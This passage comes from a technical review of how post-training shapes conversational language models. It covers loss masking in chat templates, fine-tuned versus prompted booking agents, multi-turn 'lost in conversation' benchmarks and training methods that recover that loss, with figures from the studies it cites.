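where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model predicts that a player will forgive 60 percent of the time and retaliate 40 percent, and forgiveness earns 2 more units of reward. With β = 1, the odds of forgiveness are multiplied by about 7.4, and retaliation falls to 8 percent. The original estimate is still there in a sense, because anyone who knew the rewards could divide them out again.

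The study argues that simple forgetting would have made tuned models worse everywhere, not just in long games. This makes wholesale forgetting unlikely, but a model could lose some knowledge of how people retaliate and still improve on lotteries by getting better at reasoning about probabilities.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of tasks that have even less to do with conversation. Its collection of psychology experiments contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants press a key to say whether "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" is a real word. Post-training made the models worse at predicting people's responses in nearly every comparison.

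The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. It was larger in newer models, rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference. But further training on some of the experiments improved predictions on new ones by 0.28 standard deviations, so training after pretraining doesn't have to make a model less like people.

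### Does the loss matter, and can training reverse it?

But an assistant isn't supposed to talk like a typical person. Few users want it to retaliate, make typing errors or leave without saying goodbye. A developer who wants only a good assistant may reasonably accept worse predictions of human turns. Post-training also doesn't make every aspect of talk less human. Blevins and colleagues found that tuned models were closer to people than base models on most measures of adapting to a partner.

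The reply works less well for grounding, because the people in the 2023 study were playing helpers, and a good supporter or teacher asks questions before giving advice. An assistant in that role needs to do the same, even if it needs none of an ordinary user's other habits. The reply also fails when the model is used to simulate people, since an assistant tested only on patient, well-organised simulated users may do badly with real ones.

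In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show that further training can restore human-like turns, but the training target matters. They started with a three-billion-parameter assistant model and had it predict the next turn in everyday conversations. Two judges, who didn't know which turn was real, preferred the model's turn to the human one 36.5 percent of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning on 76,052 examples of human turns, this rose to 47.25 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the judges had no preference.

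The researchers then let the model reason before it replied. They rewarded its reasoning z for making the real turn y more probable after the conversation x, using the fact that

log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)]

where E is the average over the model's possible reasoning. Raising the right-hand side raises a minimum for the quantity they wanted to improve. This brought the preference rate to 49.75 percent, though with only 100 test conversations the difference from ordinary fine-tuning could be chance.

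When another language model instead rewarded replies for matching the meaning and information of the real turn, the model did much worse than it had without training. It wrote long, overly agreeable replies and won no comparisons. Gul and colleagues found a similar effect. Their simulators that were rewarded by a language model for naturalness passed their naturalness test at most 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for one with no reward for naturalness.

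Preference training can also make a model's style more human. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is which. They derived 16 traits that help tell the two apart, combined them into a score, and trained seven assistant models to prefer higher-scoring conversations. People who chatted with the models were more likely to find one human-like if it had this training.

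Short, casual replies have the most weight in the score, followed by small typing errors. Natural follow-up questions have a negative weight, possibly because the machines in those tests asked so many. Training an assistant to seem more human by this score could therefore make it less likely to ask the questions a good human helper would.

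## Which training suits which dialogue system

A developer who wants an assistant to ask good questions can train it on conversations in which the assistant asks them. The format of those examples also determines which parts of a conversation the model learns to produce.

### One exchange as a training sequence

Imagine a restaurant training a booking assistant. In one example, the assistant asks what it can book, the user wants a table for two on Friday, and the assistant asks for a time. A chat template turns these three turns into one sequence:

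| Part of the sequence, in order | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens an assistant turn | No |
| "What can I book for you?" | Yes |
| End-of-turn token | Yes |
| Marker that opens a user turn | No |
| "A table for two on Friday." | No |
| End-of-turn token | No |
| Marker that opens an assistant turn | No |
| "What time?" | Yes |
| End-of-turn token | Yes |

The loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that count:

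L = −Σ mᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) / Σ mᵢ

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and mᵢ is 1 if that token counts and 0 if it doesn't. The model still takes the user's request as input, and its later predictions depend on that request.

A base model can already predict the format of a written conversation, but it may assign a very low probability to the end-of-turn token. For example, if "What", "time" and the question mark have surprisals of 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the end-of-turn token has a probability of 1/1024, or a surprisal of 10 bits, then that token accounts for 10 of the turn's 14 bits. Much of the early improvement will therefore come from learning to end the turn.

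The opening markers show whose turn comes next. The software inserts them, so the model doesn't need to learn to write them. The model learns what a new marker means during training, because the loss on the words that follow depends on how it represents the marker.

The model learns from the assistant's words which of many plausible replies to give. In this example, the assistant asks for a time. If the examples showed it booking seven o'clock without asking, the model would learn to guess. A developer can also mask a bad assistant turn, such as an answer the user later corrects, and train only on the better answer that follows. To build a simulated user, as in the user language models described earlier, the developer reverses the mask and trains only on the user's turns.

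### Training a booking agent

Budzianowski and Vulić (2019), in *Hello, It's GPT-2*, fine-tuned the general language models GPT and GPT-2 on MultiWOZ's 10,438 booking conversations. They wrote everything the models needed as plain text, including what the user had asked for so far and how many matches the database contained. They compared these models with a neural network designed for the task.

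People who chose between single replies preferred GPT to the specialised network by 59 percent to 41, but preferred the network to GPT-2 by 55 to 45. They rated GPT and GPT-2 almost equally. Each pair received a little over 300 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about six points, so the preference for GPT over the network is probably real, but the preference for the network over GPT-2 could be due to chance. Automatic scores depended on how the systems picked words. The specialised network met all the user's requests more often than the larger GPT-2 when each system took the most probable word (64.6 percent against 61.4), but less often when they sampled words (57.6 against 61.2).

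A general model with modest fine-tuning could roughly match a purpose-built system. Budzianowski and Vulić fine-tuned every GPT model they tested, so their study can't show whether prompting alone would have been enough.

In *DialoGLUE*, Mehri, Eric and Hakkani-Tur (2020) tested whether extra training on general conversation helps a model understand requests. They trained BERT further on nearly 700 million open-domain conversations to make ConvBERT. They then fine-tuned BERT and ConvBERT on seven datasets, with tasks such as recognising what a bank customer wants or finding the time in a restaurant booking.

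ConvBERT, a version of BERT trained further on conversations, averaged 86.01 across the tasks, while ordinary BERT averaged 86.08, so the conversations alone did not help. They helped only when Mehri and colleagues also trained the models to fill in hidden words in each task's own text, before and during fine-tuning. ConvBERT then averaged 86.89, while BERT with the same added training averaged 85.92.

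On MultiWOZ, where the model has to track everything the user has asked for, training on text from the benchmark's seven datasets helped more than the 700 million conversations did. BERT reached 58.5 percent after training on the benchmark text, while the best ConvBERT result without that text was 56.6 percent. As with DialoGPT's Reddit training, a small amount of the right kind of dialogue helped more than a much larger amount of another kind.

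### A tuned small model against a prompted large one

Those models are much weaker than today's, and a developer can now prompt a large assistant model instead. Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, compared the two approaches on conversations that switch between a task and small talk. For instance, someone booking a train might start talking about an earlier trip, and the agent should respond and then return to the booking.

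To create such conversations, the researchers added small talk to MultiWOZ and another dataset. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these conversations, then gave it preference training on 3,009 pairs of replies. They prompted GPT-4o with four example conversations. At each turn, the models had to recognise whether the user was chatting or pursuing a task and, if pursuing a task, what the user wanted.

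| System | Correct turns | Conversations with every turn correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with four examples | 86.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuned with preference training | 96.2% | 75.7% |

The fine-tuned models were less than ten points more accurate per turn, but their share of conversations without a mistake was roughly twice as high. This is about what we would expect if mistakes were independent. With 87 percent accuracy per turn, an eight-turn conversation has no mistakes about a third of the time, compared with almost three-quarters of the time at 96 percent.

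Preference training hardly changed accuracy but improved the replies. An AI judge preferred the fine-tuned Llama's replies to GPT-4o's 23.2 percent of the time before preference training and 40.9 percent afterwards, with many ties. Human judges, who couldn't rate any single quality a tie, preferred the final model 70.1 percent of the time in a sample of 77 conversations.

Part of the fine-tuned model's advantage came from learning patterns specific to this dataset. Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on FusedChat, an older dataset whose conversations switch between task and small talk at most once. That model got every turn right in only 33.2 percent of the new conversations, slightly less often than the prompted GPT-4o. The model trained on the new conversations got every turn right in 34.1 percent of FusedChat conversations, compared with 60.5 percent for the model trained on FusedChat.

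The study is good evidence for fine-tuning a booking agent when the developer has examples that closely match the conversations the agent will have. If the examples match poorly, prompting may work as well. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a leading model from 2026 would probably narrow the gap.

### When the user reveals a task gradually

An agent can handle each message well and still fail when the details it needs are spread over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by splitting each of 600 requests from existing tests across several messages. In one maths problem, the first message asks only how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he makes in an hour, the number he wants and how fast they melt.

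GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The six tasks included writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents. The researchers tested 15 assistant models and ran each request ten times.

The models scored on average 39 percent lower when they received a request in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 percent on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 percent on database queries. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95 percent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scores fell even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations. In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues explain that a model got credit for its best answer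 in a conversation but had only one attempt in the single-message tests.

To separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it, the researchers looked at the ten scores S for each request and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of S
unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability more than doubled. Good and bad runs of the same request differed by about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended much more on chance.

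Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier details with each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks only from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the full request at once. The models were not told that more details were coming, so the test measures their default behaviour. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a 2026 study of search-based question answering that split requests in the same way, 44.2 percent of assistant turns attempted an answer, but 40.7 percent asked for clarification.

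### Do newer models still get lost?

Models from 2026 still show this problem, but less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent when Laban's team repeated the test. Some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

Li, Fu and colleagues reran the six tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the details arrived gradually rather than all at once, and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok had the highest score on complete requests but not the smallest loss, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily lose less in conversation. The study did not include the strongest models released later in the year, which may lose less.

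Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies were misleading them. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovered only about a seventh of the average loss, so most of the problem must have another cause.

The effect also varied by task. Removing earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on calls to software tools but lowered them by 13.3 on writing Python functions, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code were useful. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by deleting everything the assistant has said.

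Other tests also show lower scores later in a conversation, but they are harder to interpret, partly because follow-up questions may simply be more difficult. When GPT-5 answered real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), its score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests to a tool-using agent and 68.6 percent on the second follow-up, but the paper warns that its judge could not see some of the evidence from earlier turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, shows more specifically that models often act before the user's conditions for acting have been met.

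### Training on whole conversations

Preference training usually rewards one reply at a time. An immediate answer can earn a better rating than a question, even if the question would have led to a better result three turns later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes:

reward(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, g is the user's goal and f is a possible continuation. E is the average over continuations, which the software generates by having GPT-4o-mini play the user. R is success at the task plus an AI judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for length.

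Suppose an immediate answer leads to success in four of ten continuations, while a question leads to success in eight but adds 0.1 to the length penalty. Without the judge's rating, the reward is 0.4 for the answer and 0.7 for the question, so training favours the question.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. On difficult maths problems, it solved 11.0 percent before training, 12.5 percent with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and 16.5 percent after the best version of the training. The test had 200 problems, so the gain over prompting was only eight more correct answers. The AI judge's ratings for engagement rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on document writing, but the training had directly rewarded such ratings.

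A study with 201 people is better evidence. They wrote documents with either the new model or one without this training. The new model raised their satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tackled Laban's problem directly by having a model teach itself. They first fine-tuned it on maths problems that arrive in pieces, with replies that wait or ask for what is missing. In the second stage, one copy of the model received all the pieces in a single message, while the copy in training received them over several turns. Training then brought the second copy's predictions closer to the first's by reducing

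D_JS(p ‖ q) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

at each token of the final answer. Here p and q are the two copies' probabilities for the next token. The mask covered all the earlier turns, including the assistant's, because only at the end did both copies have the same information.

They measured the share of the loss that training recovered:

recovery = (score after − score before) / (single-message score − score before)

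Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 89.4 percent on maths problems when it received each problem in one message and 61.2 percent when the problem arrived in parts over several messages. Training raised the second score to 82.4 percent, recovering 75 percent of the loss. Llama 3.1 8B's score on problems given in parts rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent with training, which recovered the whole loss, but the first stage of training alone raised it only to 55.6 percent. After further training on a few dozen to about 200 examples, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls.

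Since the model was its own teacher for the final answers, this is strong evidence that it already had the mathematical ability and needed to learn how to use it in a conversation. For this fault, four methods without training, such as telling the model to wait for all the details, helped little or made things worse.

However, the simulated users were cooperative and nearly always gave correct information. All five models had also gone through instruction tuning, which may have trained them to answer too soon. Testing a base model with a good prompt would help determine whether instruction tuning was the cause.

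*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. In some of its training conversations, the user never supplies a necessary detail, and the model has to decline to answer. Without such examples, a model could learn to always answer once the user stops adding details.

### Learning from what users say next

The usual mask ignores one useful source of information, the user's response to the assistant. Someone who writes "I asked for one word" has explained what was wrong with the previous answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned such messages into a training signal. For each token yᵢ of the assistant's reply, they compare two probabilities from the same model:

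Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here x is the conversation before the reply and o is the user's next message. If the model gave a long explanation a probability of 0.8 at some point, but would give it only 0.1 with the user's complaint in its input, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio 0.1/0.8 is −3. Training then makes that explanation less likely, without anyone having to label the reply as good or bad.

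Researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat. Qwen3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3 4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but its score on difficult maths and programming requests fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

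The improvements are modest, but they show that real users' replies contain usable information about what makes a good answer. Because these benchmarks mostly use single requests, they don't show that the models became better at conversation. Testing the trained models on Laban's gradual requests would be a natural next step.

### Matching the training to the system

Instruction tuning followed by preference training is still the best-supported approach for a general assistant, with whole conversations added to the training data to make the assistant steadier. A task agent can start from the resulting model. A simulated user has more to gain from a base model, because assistant training makes a model worse at predicting what people say.

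The choice is less clear for a companion or a fictional character. Assistant models can drift back to their default identity, which is a reason to start from a base model. But base models can go off topic, and LaMDA's fine-tuning made its characters much more helpful without making them less consistent. We lack a direct comparison of the two starting points.

Spoken agents need recordings to learn timing, but there is only weak evidence that they should start from a text model.

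| System | Starting checkpoint | Further training | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Base model | Instruction tuning and preference training, then whole conversations with details missing at first | Strong for the first two. Moderate for whole conversations, mostly from small models and simulated users |
| Task agent | Instruction-tuned model | Conversations that closely match the task, including digressions, then preference training | Moderate, from Yoon and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o. None against the leading models of late 2026 |
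| Simulated user | Base model | Real conversations, with the loss only on the user's turns | Moderate. Direct comparisons favour a base model, but the best simulator described here started from a tuned one |
| Companion or character | Unclear | A small set of conversations in the intended style | Moderate for the training, mainly from chatbots of 2019 and 2020. None for the choice of checkpoint |
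| Spoken agent | Text model | A large amount of speech, then conversations with each speaker on a separate channel | Strong that timing requires speech data. Weak for starting from text, and none on whether a base or tuned text model is better |
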